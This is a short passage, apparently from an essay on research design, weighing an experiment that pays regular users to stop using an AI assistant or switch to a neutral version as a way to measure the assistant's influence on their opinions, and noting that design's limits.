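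An experiment that removes influence is easier to defend than one that adds it. Paying regular users to stop using an assistant, or to switch to a neutral version, requires no deception and captures exposure that built up over years. But this design can measure only the influence that today's assistants already have, and if users' opinions stayed changed after they stopped or switched, the result would look the same as no influence.
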